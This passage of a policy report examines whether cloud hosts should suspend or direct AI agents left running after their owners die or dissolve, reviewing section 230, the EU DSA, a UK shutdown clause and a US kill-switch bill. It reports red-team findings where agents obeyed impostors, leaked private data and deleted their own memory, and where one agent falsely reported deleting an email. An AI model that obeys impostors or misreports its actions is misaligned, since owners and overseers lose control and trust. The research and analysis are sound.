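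A host could try to stretch "otherwise objectionable" to cover this. FreedomWorks' *How Big Tech gets away with censorship*, a critical account by an advocacy group, summarises how the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, read the phrase in *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes*. The court refused to limit the phrase to the kinds of material that the Communications Decency Act covers, but it also refused to let companies apply it to anything they liked. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, stresses that Congress was trying to protect users from offensive material. That purpose is far removed from suspending an agent because its owner is missing.

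Section 230(c)(1) would not protect a host in every case. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* explains that courts have used the provision to block lawsuits over a service's decision to publish or withdraw someone else's material, which might protect a host that removes an agent's posts. It would not cover switching off an agent that publishes nothing, because that is not a publishing decision. A hosted-model service has a further difficulty because companies remain liable for content they create, and its own model wrote the agent's words.

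Even where section 230 applies, it is less reassuring than it was. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes the home states of Amazon and Google, ruled on lawsuits accusing Meta and TikTok of making their services addictive. It held that section 230 is a defence to liability and not an immunity from being sued, according to the opinion in FindLaw's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Trial judges can still dismiss weak claims early, but a company that fails to get a claim dismissed under section 230 must generally wait until the case ends to appeal.

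The EFF, a digital rights group, objects that the Ninth Circuit had itself ruled in 2008 that section 230 protects websites from long legal battles as well as from losing them. Masnick and Beadon (2026) argue in *Section 230 stories* that the law's main benefit was getting bad cases dismissed early. This criticism matters for hosts because a suspended agent may be worth $400 a month, far less than the cost of defending even one lawsuit. Congress could write stronger protection, like the antitrust statute the Ninth Circuit cited, which expressly spares defendants the burden of a trial.

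### The European shield

Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for illegal material that a customer stores unless it knows about the material and fails to remove it quickly. Under Article 7, the host does not lose that exemption merely because it chooses to look for illegal material, provided it does so diligently and in good faith.

But neither article protects the host from a claim by the customer it suspends. The exemptions concern liability for customers' illegal material, whereas a founder who returned to find a lawful agent switched off would be suing over the lost service. If the agent had published nothing and broken no law, Article 7 would not apply, because the host would have no illegal material to find.

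The European rules also give hosts a reason not to investigate. A host that investigates can learn of illegal material and must then act quickly or lose its exemption, but it may keep the exemption if it never looks and so never finds out. Busch (2023), in *Platform Responsibility in the European Union*, adds that it is unclear how much diligence Article 7 requires. The recitals call for proportionate, non-discriminatory action and reliable automated tools, but they set no acceptable error rate. A host also loses the hosting exemption if the customer acts under its control, which could be a problem for a host that gives an agent instructions.

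Protected discretion would therefore need new legislation in both the United States and the European Union to cover agents that publish nothing. It would impose no new duty on hosts, but it would change the law more than neutrality would.

### Private motives and neglected cases

A host with broad discretion might use a customer's absence as a pretext for suspending an agent. It might sell a competing product, want to rent the agent's graphics processors to someone else at a higher price, or dislike the customer's politics. Parler made a similar accusation against AWS with little evidence, but the contract claim did not depend on AWS's motives. Parler also could not invoke its right to free speech, because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies.

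Supporters of protected discretion can answer that a host acting on a pretext is not acting in good faith, so the shield would not apply. European law goes further, since Article 14 of the Digital Services Act requires hosts to enforce their restrictions objectively and proportionately, with regard for customers' fundamental rights. In Busch's reading, arbitrary unequal treatment would also breach the diligence that Article 7 requires. A customer who distrusts a host can move to another, as Parler eventually tried to do.

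These safeguards depend on somebody noticing the suspension and challenging it. Dead customers cannot do this, but they lose little if the host keeps their data. Living customers who cannot respond for a while, because they are in hospital, in prison or at sea, are most at risk. They can contest the suspension when they return, but by then the agent may have missed weeks of work.

Discretion also lets a host ignore cases that would cost it money to act on. A host thinking only of its own finances would suspend an agent if pL > c + m + s, where p is the chance that the agent will cause trouble that costs the host something and L is the amount it would cost. The cost of investigating is c, the profit lost by suspending the agent is m, and the expected cost of being sued for the suspension is s. Harm to outsiders counts only if some of the cost falls on the host.

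Suppose the invented firm's host would make $2,000 in profit as the firm's $6,000 of credit runs down, and that an investigation costs $200. Even if a perfect shield reduces s to zero, suspending the agent still costs the host $2,200 in lost profit and investigation. If the chance of trouble is one in a hundred, the host gains from suspending the agent only if the trouble would cost it more than $220,000. Outsiders might lose far more than that without changing the host's decision.

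This calculation oversimplifies hosts' reasons to act. Several complaints about the same agent could make trouble seem much more likely and investigation cheaper, and a host may care about its reputation or about the victims. In the European Union, anyone can notify a host of specific illegal material. If the notice is clear enough for a diligent host to recognise the illegality without detailed legal analysis, the host must act quickly or risk liability. American law is more lenient. FreedomWorks complains that courts let platforms rely on section 230(c)(1) even when they knowingly leave illegal material up.

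Notices of illegal material help only when the agent has produced something illegal that an outsider can identify. A former employee's letter saying that the hypothetical firm had dissolved and its agent was still running would not qualify. A host with protected discretion could suspend the agent immediately, or take no action and continue to draw down the firm's credit.

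## The case for a legal duty to suspend

The first reason for a legal duty is that a host profiting from an ownerless agent has little incentive to stop it for the sake of outsiders, and goodwill is a weak safeguard.

A legal duty would also answer Prince and Starzak's objection that private companies lack the legitimacy to make such decisions, because a legislature would decide when a host must suspend an agent. Hosts might benefit too. Customers would find it harder to win a lawsuit over a suspension the law required than over one the host chose to make, and careful hosts would no longer lose income to competitors that don't check for abandoned agents.

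Governments already use private companies to enforce rules on their customers, as Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud*, the fullest argument for giving hosts a public role. Regulating a few companies is easier than watching everyone who uses them. Airlines must check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse boarding. Banks must verify customers, keep records and act against illicit payments. Hosts already have legal duties over child sexual abuse material.

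### What an enforcer would do

Heim and colleagues propose four roles for compute providers. A securer protects customers' models and data from theft. A record keeper tracks how much computing power each customer uses, and a verifier checks who customers are and whether their activities match what they told regulators. An enforcer restricts or cuts off access for customers who break the rules.

A provider can enforce the duty because it runs the data centre and can shut out a customer whether or not the customer cooperates. It can start by slowing a workload or limiting its computing power while somebody investigates, much as a bank holds a suspicious payment. It can also turn off the one workload that causes concern, or close the whole account and report the customer to the authorities. Heim and colleagues also mention fines.

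A provider's reason to act could come from several sources. A regulator might refuse a developer a licence and tell providers not to serve it. Police might pass on intelligence. The provider might itself find a breach of the law or of its terms of service. Heim and colleagues suggest expanding those terms to cover safe AI development. They also want to keep verification separate from enforcement, so that a provider can act on information it didn't gather itself. That suits unsupervised agents well, because a relative or former employee may know that the customer is gone long before the provider could find out.

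Two of their examples are close to the case of unsupervised agents. In the first, providers would disable AI systems whose activity is "undesirable, uncontrollable, or in violation of regulations", such as a system that spreads like a computer worm. In the second, providers could pause deployed models that are actively causing harm. A legal duty would need a narrower term than "undesirable", because no court could fairly punish a host for failing to stop whatever somebody finds undesirable.

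The paper rates cutting off an account as highly feasible, and providers do it routinely. In 2024, they could not cut off a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. Any host could therefore comply with a duty to suspend an account, but a bare host might not be able to suspend the agent while leaving the customer's website running.

Heim and colleagues used Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, as their case study. The order called for US providers to report any foreign customer who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). Under the order and the rules proposed to carry it out, the government could also make providers restrict foreign customers with a record of using American cloud services for cyberattacks. Neither the order nor the proposed rules required a provider to stop a customer from training a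 dangerous model. Heim and colleagues concluded that providers could become real enforcers only if the government took new powers and set up an appeals process.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so anyone who wants American hosts to act as enforcers has less existing law to build on. The case for the four roles doesn't depend on the order.

### From training runs to small agents

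Egan and Heim (2023) had made part of this argument a few months earlier, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. A know-your-customer check verifies a customer's identity, as banks must. Under their scheme, American providers would check customers whose use of computing power passed a threshold, keep records, report high-risk customers to the government and deny access to those of concern. The government would revise the threshold regularly as training methods improved. At the time, US cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI computing.

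They preferred controls on cloud services to controls on chip sales because once a chip has gone abroad, the seller cannot take it back or control how the buyer uses it. A cloud company rents out computing power and can cut it off at any time, whether the customer is renting a $120-a-month machine or a training cluster. This is the part of the argument most useful for dealing with unsupervised agents.

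Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing power is a practical point of control over AI in general, because it has four properties that data and algorithms mostly lack. Authorities can detect it, since large clusters fill buildings and use a lot of electricity. Its owners can deny people access to it. Regulators can measure it by counting chips or operations. And a few companies control the supply.

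All three works are mainly about training large models. Egan and Heim exclude the computing power that runs finished models from their discussion. Heim and colleagues include it, but only for frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and they would exempt smaller customers. They estimate that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. At that rate, a single H100 would need nearly 15,000 years, and the invented firm's machine may not contain even one.

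A host can exclude a small agent by switching off its machine, but it usually can't detect one. A big training run keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy and exchanges little data with the outside internet. An agent whose model runs elsewhere mostly waits for replies and moves small amounts of text, as an ordinary web application does. The host can measure the agent's computing use, since it bills for it, but that use is a poor guide to risk because an agent can send a defamatory email with almost no computing power. In training, by contrast, more computing power generally produces a more capable model.

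Few companies can supply 60,000 advanced chips, and although many more rent out small machines, that market is still concentrated. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons technology committee, citing an official estimate that AWS and Microsoft hold 70% to 80% of the public cloud market. A duty on those two companies would therefore cover most of the market, although anyone wanting to avoid the duty could easily rent from another provider.

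Know-your-customer checks would help hosts find out when a customer has dissolved, though customers would lose some privacy. A host that had recorded the invented firm's registered name and number could later look up whether it still existed. Egan and Heim intended the checks for a different purpose. In a footnote, they imagine an AI agent that seeks out more computing power so that it can copy itself, and they recommend making sure that only legitimate legal entities can rent any. That might stop an agent from opening its own account, but it would not have stopped the invented firm, which was a legitimate company when it signed up.

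Heim and colleagues also list factors besides computing power that might one day bring a deployed system under closer oversight, though they leave the details to future research. One is the system's ability to act with limited direct supervision, which is much closer to what makes an unsupervised agent worrying than the number of operations it uses.

### New clause 12 in the United Kingdom

Legislators have since drafted shutdown duties of their own. By June 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had tabled new clause 12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the UK's rules for protecting essential services from cyberattack. Eleven other Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs sponsored the clause.

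The clause, headed *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), would have let regulations empower a minister to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre uses or deploys. Its definition of an AI system covers almost any agent, but the system must also be available to a substantial number of people in the UK, or to organisations that provide essential services.

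A minister could have used the power only in an emergency. They would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped compromise important computer networks, and that the compromise posed a "catastrophic risk". The term meant a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life. The power would have applied whether the system acted by itself or a person misused it.

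Most of the everyday burden would have fallen on data centre operators. Regulations would have had to require them to install shutdown equipment, set up secure channels for the minister's orders, and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, an operator would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. An operator that failed to meet these requirements would have committed an offence. If a minister reasonably believed that an operator had committed the offence, or might be about to, regulations could have let the minister close the premises or have systems turned off. The minister would have had to explain any shutdown order to Parliament within seven days, and operators could have gone to the High Court.

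The secure channel would also be useful in much smaller cases. A host that receives an emailed demand to suspend a customer has to decide whether the sender is a regulator, a rival or a thief. If it has been settled in advance how genuine instructions will arrive, the host can more easily act on them quickly and ignore the rest.

MPs debated the clause on 16 June 2026, and the bill moved to the House of Lords the next day, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). The idea returned in the Lords in early September, when the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones proposed emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems and data centres. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, called the powers "a necessary safeguard" in ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (2026). He also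 urged the government to buy British cloud services, which Civo sells.

The government refused the proposal that month. But ministers were exploring new powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security, as Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*.

On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help establish how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and later regulations will set out the details. Smith's (2026) *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece complaining of too little scrutiny, describes a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models, and penalise those that refuse.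 If a data centre relied on an AI model, the model's developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier.

On this account, the government's clause is aimed at developers, since it would use a data centre's reliance on a model to reach the company that made the model. New clause 12 would instead have made data centres responsible for shutting down AI systems. Neither clause requires a host to find out whether its customers still exist. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the bill was still going through Parliament four days later, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

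### The AI Kill Switch Act in the United States

The American proposal, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026), is a House bill whose text dates from 13 July. It applies to a company only if the company operates a covered AI system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers that technology to others. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. An AI system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Companies that offer such a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

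The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the national cybersecurity agency, would have to update these definitions every year, considering the cost to small businesses and the capabilities of current systems. The agency could therefore include smaller companies without new legislation.

The bill would require covered companies to be able to stop a system from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down completely. The power to suspend accounts matters most for unsupervised agents. It covers accounts that risk breaking the law or the company's terms of service, as well as those that risk causing a serious incident. But a company would only need to be able to suspend such an account, and would not have to do so until the government ordered it.

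When writing the detailed rules, the agency would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving services that depend on it to a backup. It would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. A company would have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it.

The government could issue an emergency order only after a "covered incident". Unintended behaviour would qualify if it killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage. Other incidents would qualify regardless of how much harm they caused, including interfering with a lawful instruction to shut the system down, hiding actions or capabilities from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

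That last definition fits unsupervised agents badly. Lieu's bill addresses systems that depart from their instructions, but an abandoned agent may cause trouble by continuing to follow them. Suppose MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a software maintainer in a blog post, was running on a covered model and wrote the post without direction. The post might count as a loss-of-control incident, even though the agent's owner was alive. The invented firm's agent would not qualify, because it is still pursuing the goal its founders gave it.

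A company that received an order would have to preserve the model and its operating records, tell affected users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. It could appeal, but asking the agency to reconsider would not pause the order. The penalty would be up to $20 million a day for disobeying the order and up to $2 million a day for other breaches. The company would not be fined for minor breaches that it corrected within 30 days. In setting a fine, the government would have to weigh the company's culpability, its good faith and whether it had reported itself.

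ITPro still described the bill as a proposal in September 2026. If both chambers do not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and a member would have to reintroduce it.

### Which hosts the two proposals would reach

The proposals would bind different companies. The British column below assumes that the building in question meets the bill's definition of a data centre.

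| Type of company | New clause 12 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company with its own UK data centres that also sells access to a large model | Yes | Yes, if the model cost enough and earns enough |
| Bare host with its own UK data centre used for AI | Yes | No |
| Bare host renting space in someone else's UK data centre | Only through the building's operator | No |
| Hosted-model service running on rented machines in the UK | Only through the building's operator | Yes, if the model cost enough and earns enough |
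| Reseller of access to other companies' models | No | Possibly, if it earns $500 million a year from them |

A company in the United States that only rents out machines would have no duties under the American bill, however large it was. Heim and colleagues, by contrast, define "compute providers" as companies that rent out machines, which excludes those that only sell access to a ready-made model. The American bill would not cover an agent that uses an open-weight model on a rented machine if the customer ran the model only for its own use, because no company would be offering the model to others.

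Neither proposal would require anyone to stop the agent running on the invented firm's $1,440-a-year machine. New clause 12 might have required the data centre to have shutdown equipment, but a minister could not have ordered the agent's shutdown, because it had compromised no network and posed no catastrophic risk. The agent also probably would not have counted as available to a substantial number of people, because it sold reports to a modest list of subscribers.

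Under the American bill, renting out the machine would not make the host a covered company. If the host also supplied the model, for which the firm pays $280 a month, that part of its business might well be covered. Even then, the government could not issue an order, because no covered incident has occurred.

Agents that do serious damage could also fall below the thresholds in both proposals. The DN42 agent spent about $6,500 in a day, and at that rate it would have taken about 42 years to cause $100 million in damage. Both proposals are meant for disasters, and high thresholds make sense for powers as drastic as closing a data centre. A law that covers an abandoned agent draining a bank account or harassing a few people needs a much lower threshold and a much milder power.

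### What current rules require of hosts

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its main duties on companies that develop AI systems, bring them to market or use them professionally. A company that only rents out machines does none of these things, although a host that sells its own models has duties as their developer.

The Act contains a duty to suspend, but it falls on the customer. A business that uses a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must monitor it and stop using it if there is reason to think that it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. If that business dissolves and leaves the system running, the Act does not pass the duty to the host.

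In early 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for cloud services. It would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, including the people who ultimately own or control it, and to report large foreign training runs. Heim and colleagues note criticism that such broad checks would do little against cyberattacks while harming privacy and American competitiveness. The rule has stalled and places no duty on hosts. Even in force, it would not have helped an American host learn that an American customer had dissolved.

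A newer American rule does affect hosts. Since 19 November 2026, advanced AI chips have needed a licence if they are used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Egan and Heim had warned in 2023 that Chinese companies could rent chips that export controls stopped them from buying. In practice, a host with such chips now needs to know whether its large customers are Chinese, but not whether any customer is still alive. The rule doesn't cover cheap machines without advanced chips.

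The Digital Services Act's requirement to act on notices of illegal material is still the closest thing to a duty covering the hypothetical firm's agent, but it would not apply to lawful reports.

### Analysis: the terms of a duty for unsupervised agents

Neither bill sets out a duty designed for agents whose customers are gone. The terms suggested here are this report's own analysis, based on the two bills and on procedures hosts already follow.

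The duty to suspend could begin when a host receives a specific notice that identifies the account or machine, gives evidence that the customer has died, dissolved or become unreachable, and describes what the software is still doing. A former employee's letter about the invented firm would qualify if it came with an official record of the dissolution. The law could not easily require hosts to search for unsupervised agents, because European law rules out a general duty to monitor and a bare host could not search well.

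Legislators would also have to decide whether the duty applies whenever the customer is gone, or only if the agent is also causing harm. Requiring harm would add little, because a host can usually suspend a harmful agent under its contract and often has reason to. A duty based on absence alone would let a host stop an agent before it did damage, but it would also stop the invented firm's useful agent, and a loosely written law could take down a dead person's blog. Limiting the duty to software that spends money, contacts outsiders or changes other people's systems without a person's approval would exempt the blog.

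Nobody has documented an agent that kept running after its customer died or dissolved, so a legal duty to suspend may address a problem that hardly exists. If the duty applied only when a host received a notice, a rare problem would place a limited burden on hosts because they would receive few genuine notices. They would still have to deal with false ones, including from competitors and from governments that want a critic's agent switched off. Requiring official evidence of death or dissolution would filter out many of these. Claims that a customer is merely unreachable are easier to invent and deserve more suspicion.

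Before suspending the agent, the host should try to reach anyone who might have authority over it. A law could adopt the procedure that Google Cloud uses when somebody claims a project that appears to have no owner, which takes up to a week. The law could also require the host to contact any reseller and whoever has taken over a dissolved company's property. The host would need some assurance that a person sent any reply, because an agent with access to the account's mailbox could answer on its own behalf.

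A week's delay makes little difference with the invented firm, whose agent spends just over $90 in that time. At the DN42 agent's rate, a week would cost more than $45,000. A single deadline for suspension is unlikely to suit both. The law could allow seven days when there is no sign of harm and 24 hours when the notice shows continuing damage. In urgent cases, the host would keep trying to reach the customer after the suspension.

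The host should have to keep the data, as Lieu's bill would require of companies that receive a shutdown order. Unspent credit could pay for the storage. At $10 a month, the invented firm's $6,000 would last 50 years, so the host would have no financial reason to delete anything before an heir, creditor or liquidator appeared.

The duty to suspend should not have a revenue threshold like the American bill's $500 million. Answering notices is little work for a small host that receives few of them. Exempting small hosts would also give people who don't want an agent stopped an obvious place to run it.

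The size of the fine affects how sure a host needs to be that nobody is in charge before it suspends a customer. Let u be the host's estimate of the chance that nobody is in charge, q the chance that a regulator discovers a wrongful failure to suspend, F the fine, and m the profit the host loses by suspending. If the law protects the host from lawsuits and the host considers only money, it will suspend when u × q × F > m.

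Suppose the host would lose $2,000 in profit by suspending a customer, as in the invented example, and that regulators discover one failure to suspend in ten. A $10,000 fine would have no effect, because even a host certain that the customer was gone would expect to pay only $1,000. With a $25,000 fine, the host would suspend once it was more than 80% sure. The American bill's maximum fine for one day of disobeying an order is $20 million. With a fine that large, the host would suspend any customer with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being gone, including many who were in hospital, on holiday or slow to answer email.

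A moderate fine that rises for repeated failures would therefore work better than a huge one. It should apply to hosts that ignore a valid notice or skip the procedure. A host that wrote to the customer, waited and received a convincing reply should pay nothing if the reply later proves false. Otherwise, hosts will learn to suspend agents first, whatever the customer says.

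## The case for letting the host direct the agent, not only stop it

If a host has a duty to suspend the agent, the sudden stop can hurt people other than the missing customer. The agent may be holding a buyer's deposit, be halfway through a delivery, or run a service that others rely on. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023) gives the example of an agent that is arranging a meeting for five people and is turned off after sending two of the invitations, which leaves two people expecting a meeting that may never happen.

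Chemical plants have a more dangerous version of this problem. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains that halting a process abruptly can cause the leak that the operators were trying to prevent, so trained staff have to shut it down in a set order. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar trap in software, a program that starts a task when an agent stops sending it a regular signal. Anyone who stops the agent without first disabling the task will set it off.

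In the invented example, suppose 40 subscribers each paid $120 for a year of reports and are halfway through. If the host suspends the agent, they together lose $2,400 worth of reports, and nobody tells them why. A host with the power to direct the agent could have it stop selling subscriptions, deliver the reports it owes and then shut down.

### Five levels of intervention

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build in a range of responses, from slowing or pausing an agent to isolating and finally terminating it. A host's options can be ordered in a similar way, with each step involving the host more deeply in the customer's affairs.

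| Step | What a bare host can do | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Block spending | Refuse to rent the account more machines or services | Control of the agent's bank cards and cryptocurrency |
| Cut network access | Block all traffic, or traffic to chosen addresses | The content of encrypted messages |
| Freeze the agent and keep a copy | Pause the machine and save its disk, and often its memory | The keys to data that the customer encrypted |
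| Tell the agent to finish and stop | Edit the instruction files, if it can write to the disk | Knowledge of what the agent owes and to whom |
| Run the agent for others' benefit | Keep the machine on and supply more computing power | The customer's authority, and often its passwords |

A host can best block an agent's spending when the agent is buying from the host. AWS could have stopped the DN42 agent's bill from growing by refusing to rent it more machines and shutting down the ones it had. If an agent pays other companies by card, the host can at most block its connections to them. Because most internet traffic is encrypted, the host sees which addresses the machine contacts but not what it sends, so blocking a payment company would stop refunds along with purchases.

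If the host cuts the network completely, an agent whose model runs elsewhere can't decide what to do next, though background scripts on the machine may keep running. An agent with an open-weight model on the same machine could keep working, but it could no longer reach anyone outside.

Encryption matters most when the host wants a copy. If the customer encrypted the disk and kept the key, the host can copy the disk but not read it. While an ordinary machine is running, the key is usually in its memory, where a determined host could find it. Once the machine has shut down, restarting it may require a key that only a dead founder had. A host that wants to preserve the agent should therefore pause the machine and save its memory, if it can, rather than cut the power.

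Confidential computing keeps the host out more thoroughly, because the processor encrypts the running machine's memory with keys that the host's staff cannot get. The host can still cut the network or the power, but it cannot read the agent's instructions or quietly rewrite them, and it may not be able to save a running copy that can be restarted. A bare host then mostly cannot take the last two steps on the ladder, unless the customer left it some way to send instructions.

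A host that provides only the machine could restore its disk from a perfect copy, but it could not recall emails the agent had already sent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines a rollback as returning an agent to an earlier saved state and taking a compensating action, where one exists, for each thing it has done since. The agent's own software has to support this. Under the Singapore Consensus, whoever controls the agent's environment, which may be the platform provider, is responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary.

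A host that tells an agent to finish and stop cannot rely on the agent's report that it has done so. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, an agent called Ash reported that it had deleted a confidential email, but its owner could still see the email in the mailbox. Another time, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then answered the next person who wrote to it. Ash had no way to halt its own processing, so the host would still have to switch off the machine after an orderly wind-down.

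### What a hosted-model service can do

A hosted-model service can change an agent's behaviour without access to the machine the agent runs on, because the agent acts on the answers the service sends. The service can refuse a request or send back something different from what the model would normally produce.

Services already both stop and direct agents, for reasons unrelated to missing customers. Shapira and colleagues ran an agent called Quinn on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. When they asked it about politically sensitive subjects, such as the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, Moonshot's service repeatedly cut the answer short and reported only an unknown error, so Quinn could not complete ordinary research tasks. Perez describes a subtler method that Anthropic used when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, with automatic filters diverting requests about cybersecurity, biology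 and chemistry to a weaker model.

A service could in principle not only stop the agent but also direct it, by altering the model's answers. The agent's software carries out the commands the model writes, so an altered answer could make it cancel the next job or email every subscriber. Confidential computing would not prevent this, because the agent itself sends its requests to the service and acts on the replies.

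The service still sees only what the agent sends it, so it might read hundreds of requests about web pages without learning that 40 people had paid in advance. It may also know too little about its customers to act selectively. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two models, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality and withdrew both models from everyone.

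### Agents that obey strangers

Developers could make agents easier to direct by teaching them to accept commands from their hosts. A host could then tell an agent to wind down without needing access to the customer's files. Shapira and colleagues' experiment suggests that this would be risky.

The experiment ran for two weeks on six agents, and most of the researchers did not own the agent they were testing. They looked for examples of failure and did not try to measure how often failures occur. They gave the agents more access than OpenClaw's default settings allow and ignored its advice against letting untrusted people message an agent directly. The results therefore show what can go wrong, but they don't establish how likely it is in a well-protected agent.

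The agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, provided the requests did not look harmful. They listed files, moved data and ran commands, even when this did nothing for the owner. One researcher told an agent named Ash that time was running out and obtained a list of 124 emails, then the text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give out a Social Security number when asked directly, but disclosed it when asked for the whole email containing it. The agents refused some other requests, including one for their configuration files.

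Impersonating the owner worked even better. A researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of Ash's owner. In the channel they were already using, Ash detected that the permanent user ID was wrong and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name, where Ash accepted orders to shut down, delete the files that held its memory and instructions, and give the impostor administrative access.

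If an agent were taught to obey its host, impostors could pose as the host as well as the owner, and the host would probably be easier to fake. Ash had dealt with its owner for days and was still fooled by an impostor in a new channel. The invented firm's agent might never have heard from its host, so it would have nothing to compare the first message with. A thief could pose as the host, announce a wind-down, and tell the agent to finish by sending over the subscriber list.

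An agent whose owner is gone also has nobody to correct it. In another test, a researcher spent over an hour using guilt to make Ash agree to leave a Discord server. Ash's owner ended the episode by telling Ash it could stay, and Ash complied at once.

Better authentication would solve part of this problem. A host could sign its commands with a digital key, and ordinary software could check the signature before passing a command to the model. The Singapore Consensus similarly recommends putting shutdown and override controls outside the agent's own reasoning. This works well for a command to stop, which software can carry out without the model. But the model still has to interpret a command to meet the agent's remaining obligations, and it may misinterpret even a genuine one.

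### The law on looking after a stranger's property

Other businesses also sometimes hold property whose owner has vanished. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, a warehouse in this position can use section 12 of the *Torts (Interference with Goods) Act 1977*, and landlords often use it for belongings that tenants leave behind.

Section 12 lets the warehouse sell goods the customer has not collected. It must first send notice by registered or recorded post, or have tried and failed to trace the customer by taking reasonable steps. The notice must give the customer a reasonable time to collect the goods, and at least three months if the customer owes money. The warehouse must be reasonably satisfied that the customer owns the goods. It must sell by the best method reasonably available and account to the customer for the proceeds, less the costs of sale. If it gave notice, it can also deduct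 what the customer already owed.

A cautious warehouse operator can go to court under section 13 before selling a customer's goods. If the judge authorises the sale, the customer can no longer dispute the operator's right to sell, except on appeal. The judge can also order the operator to pay the money into court, to be held for the customer.

A host could follow most of this procedure, but doing so would not give it the power to direct an agent. The Act lets a warehouse sell an abandoned van, but not use it for deliveries in the meantime. The Act also applies only if the customer is obliged to collect the goods. A warehouse holding 15 months' prepaid rent would have to end the storage contract before it could demand collection, and the invented firm's host would have to do the same.

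The Act's definition of goods also leaves out money and legal claims such as debts, so it would not cover the firm's unspent credit. It may not cover the agent's files either. In 2014 the Court of Appeal ruled against a company that managed a magazine publisher's subscriber database and had withheld the data until the publisher paid its fees. According to Pinsent Masons' *Information held in electronic databases not property which can be possessed*, the judges held that a company can control electronic data but cannot possess it, so the manager had no right to withhold a copy. On that reasoning, a host does not possess an agent's files as a warehouse possesses furniture.

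Parliament has since passed the *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, which allows a digital thing to be property even if it is neither a physical object nor a legal claim. According to the Law Commission's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent*, the courts will decide what falls into this category and which rights come with it. The Commission had already concluded that cryptocurrency tokens can be property, so the case for treating the tokens in an agent's wallet as property is stronger than the case for its memory files.

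Stored furniture also does nothing while it waits, whereas an agent can go on making promises and spending money, so straying livestock is a closer comparison. Under section 7 of the Animals Act 1971, the occupier of land may detain livestock that strays onto it and is not under anyone's control. The occupier must tell the police, and the owner if known, within 48 hours. They must feed and water the animal and are liable if it suffers from lack of care. After 14 days they may sell it at a market or by public auction, and the owner can recover any proceeds left after costs and any claim for damage.

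Parliament thus let a private person restrain an animal before its owner turned up, but gave that person no right to put it to work. The comparison supports suspending an agent more than directing it. A suspended agent is also easier to look after than a detained animal, since it needs only storage.

### Why hosts make poor managers

A host rarely knows what an agent is for. The instruction files may be years out of date or omit promises the owner made elsewhere. Even with full knowledge, the host would face choices that are not its to make. Delivering the remaining six months of reports would please the subscribers but use $2,400 of the invented firm's hosting credit, which the Crown or other creditors may also have a claim to. The host would have to guess who should get the money, whereas a liquidator would have legal rules for deciding.

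*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) distinguishes the power to shut an agent down from the agent's mandate, its authority to act for somebody. The two can belong to different parties. A host can already shut the agent down, but owning the machine does not entitle the host to decide what the agent does in the customer's name.

On the same account, when nobody holds a mandate, responsibility falls on whoever keeps the agent running and can stop it. A host that took over an agent would therefore be hard to tell from a new owner. If the host ordered refunds and the agent paid the wrong people, the host could not blame the founders. It might also lose its liability exemption in the European Union.

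OpenAI suggested that data centre operators could be partly to blame for significant, ongoing harm that they could have stopped. Suspending the agent addresses that concern without making the host decide what the agent does next.

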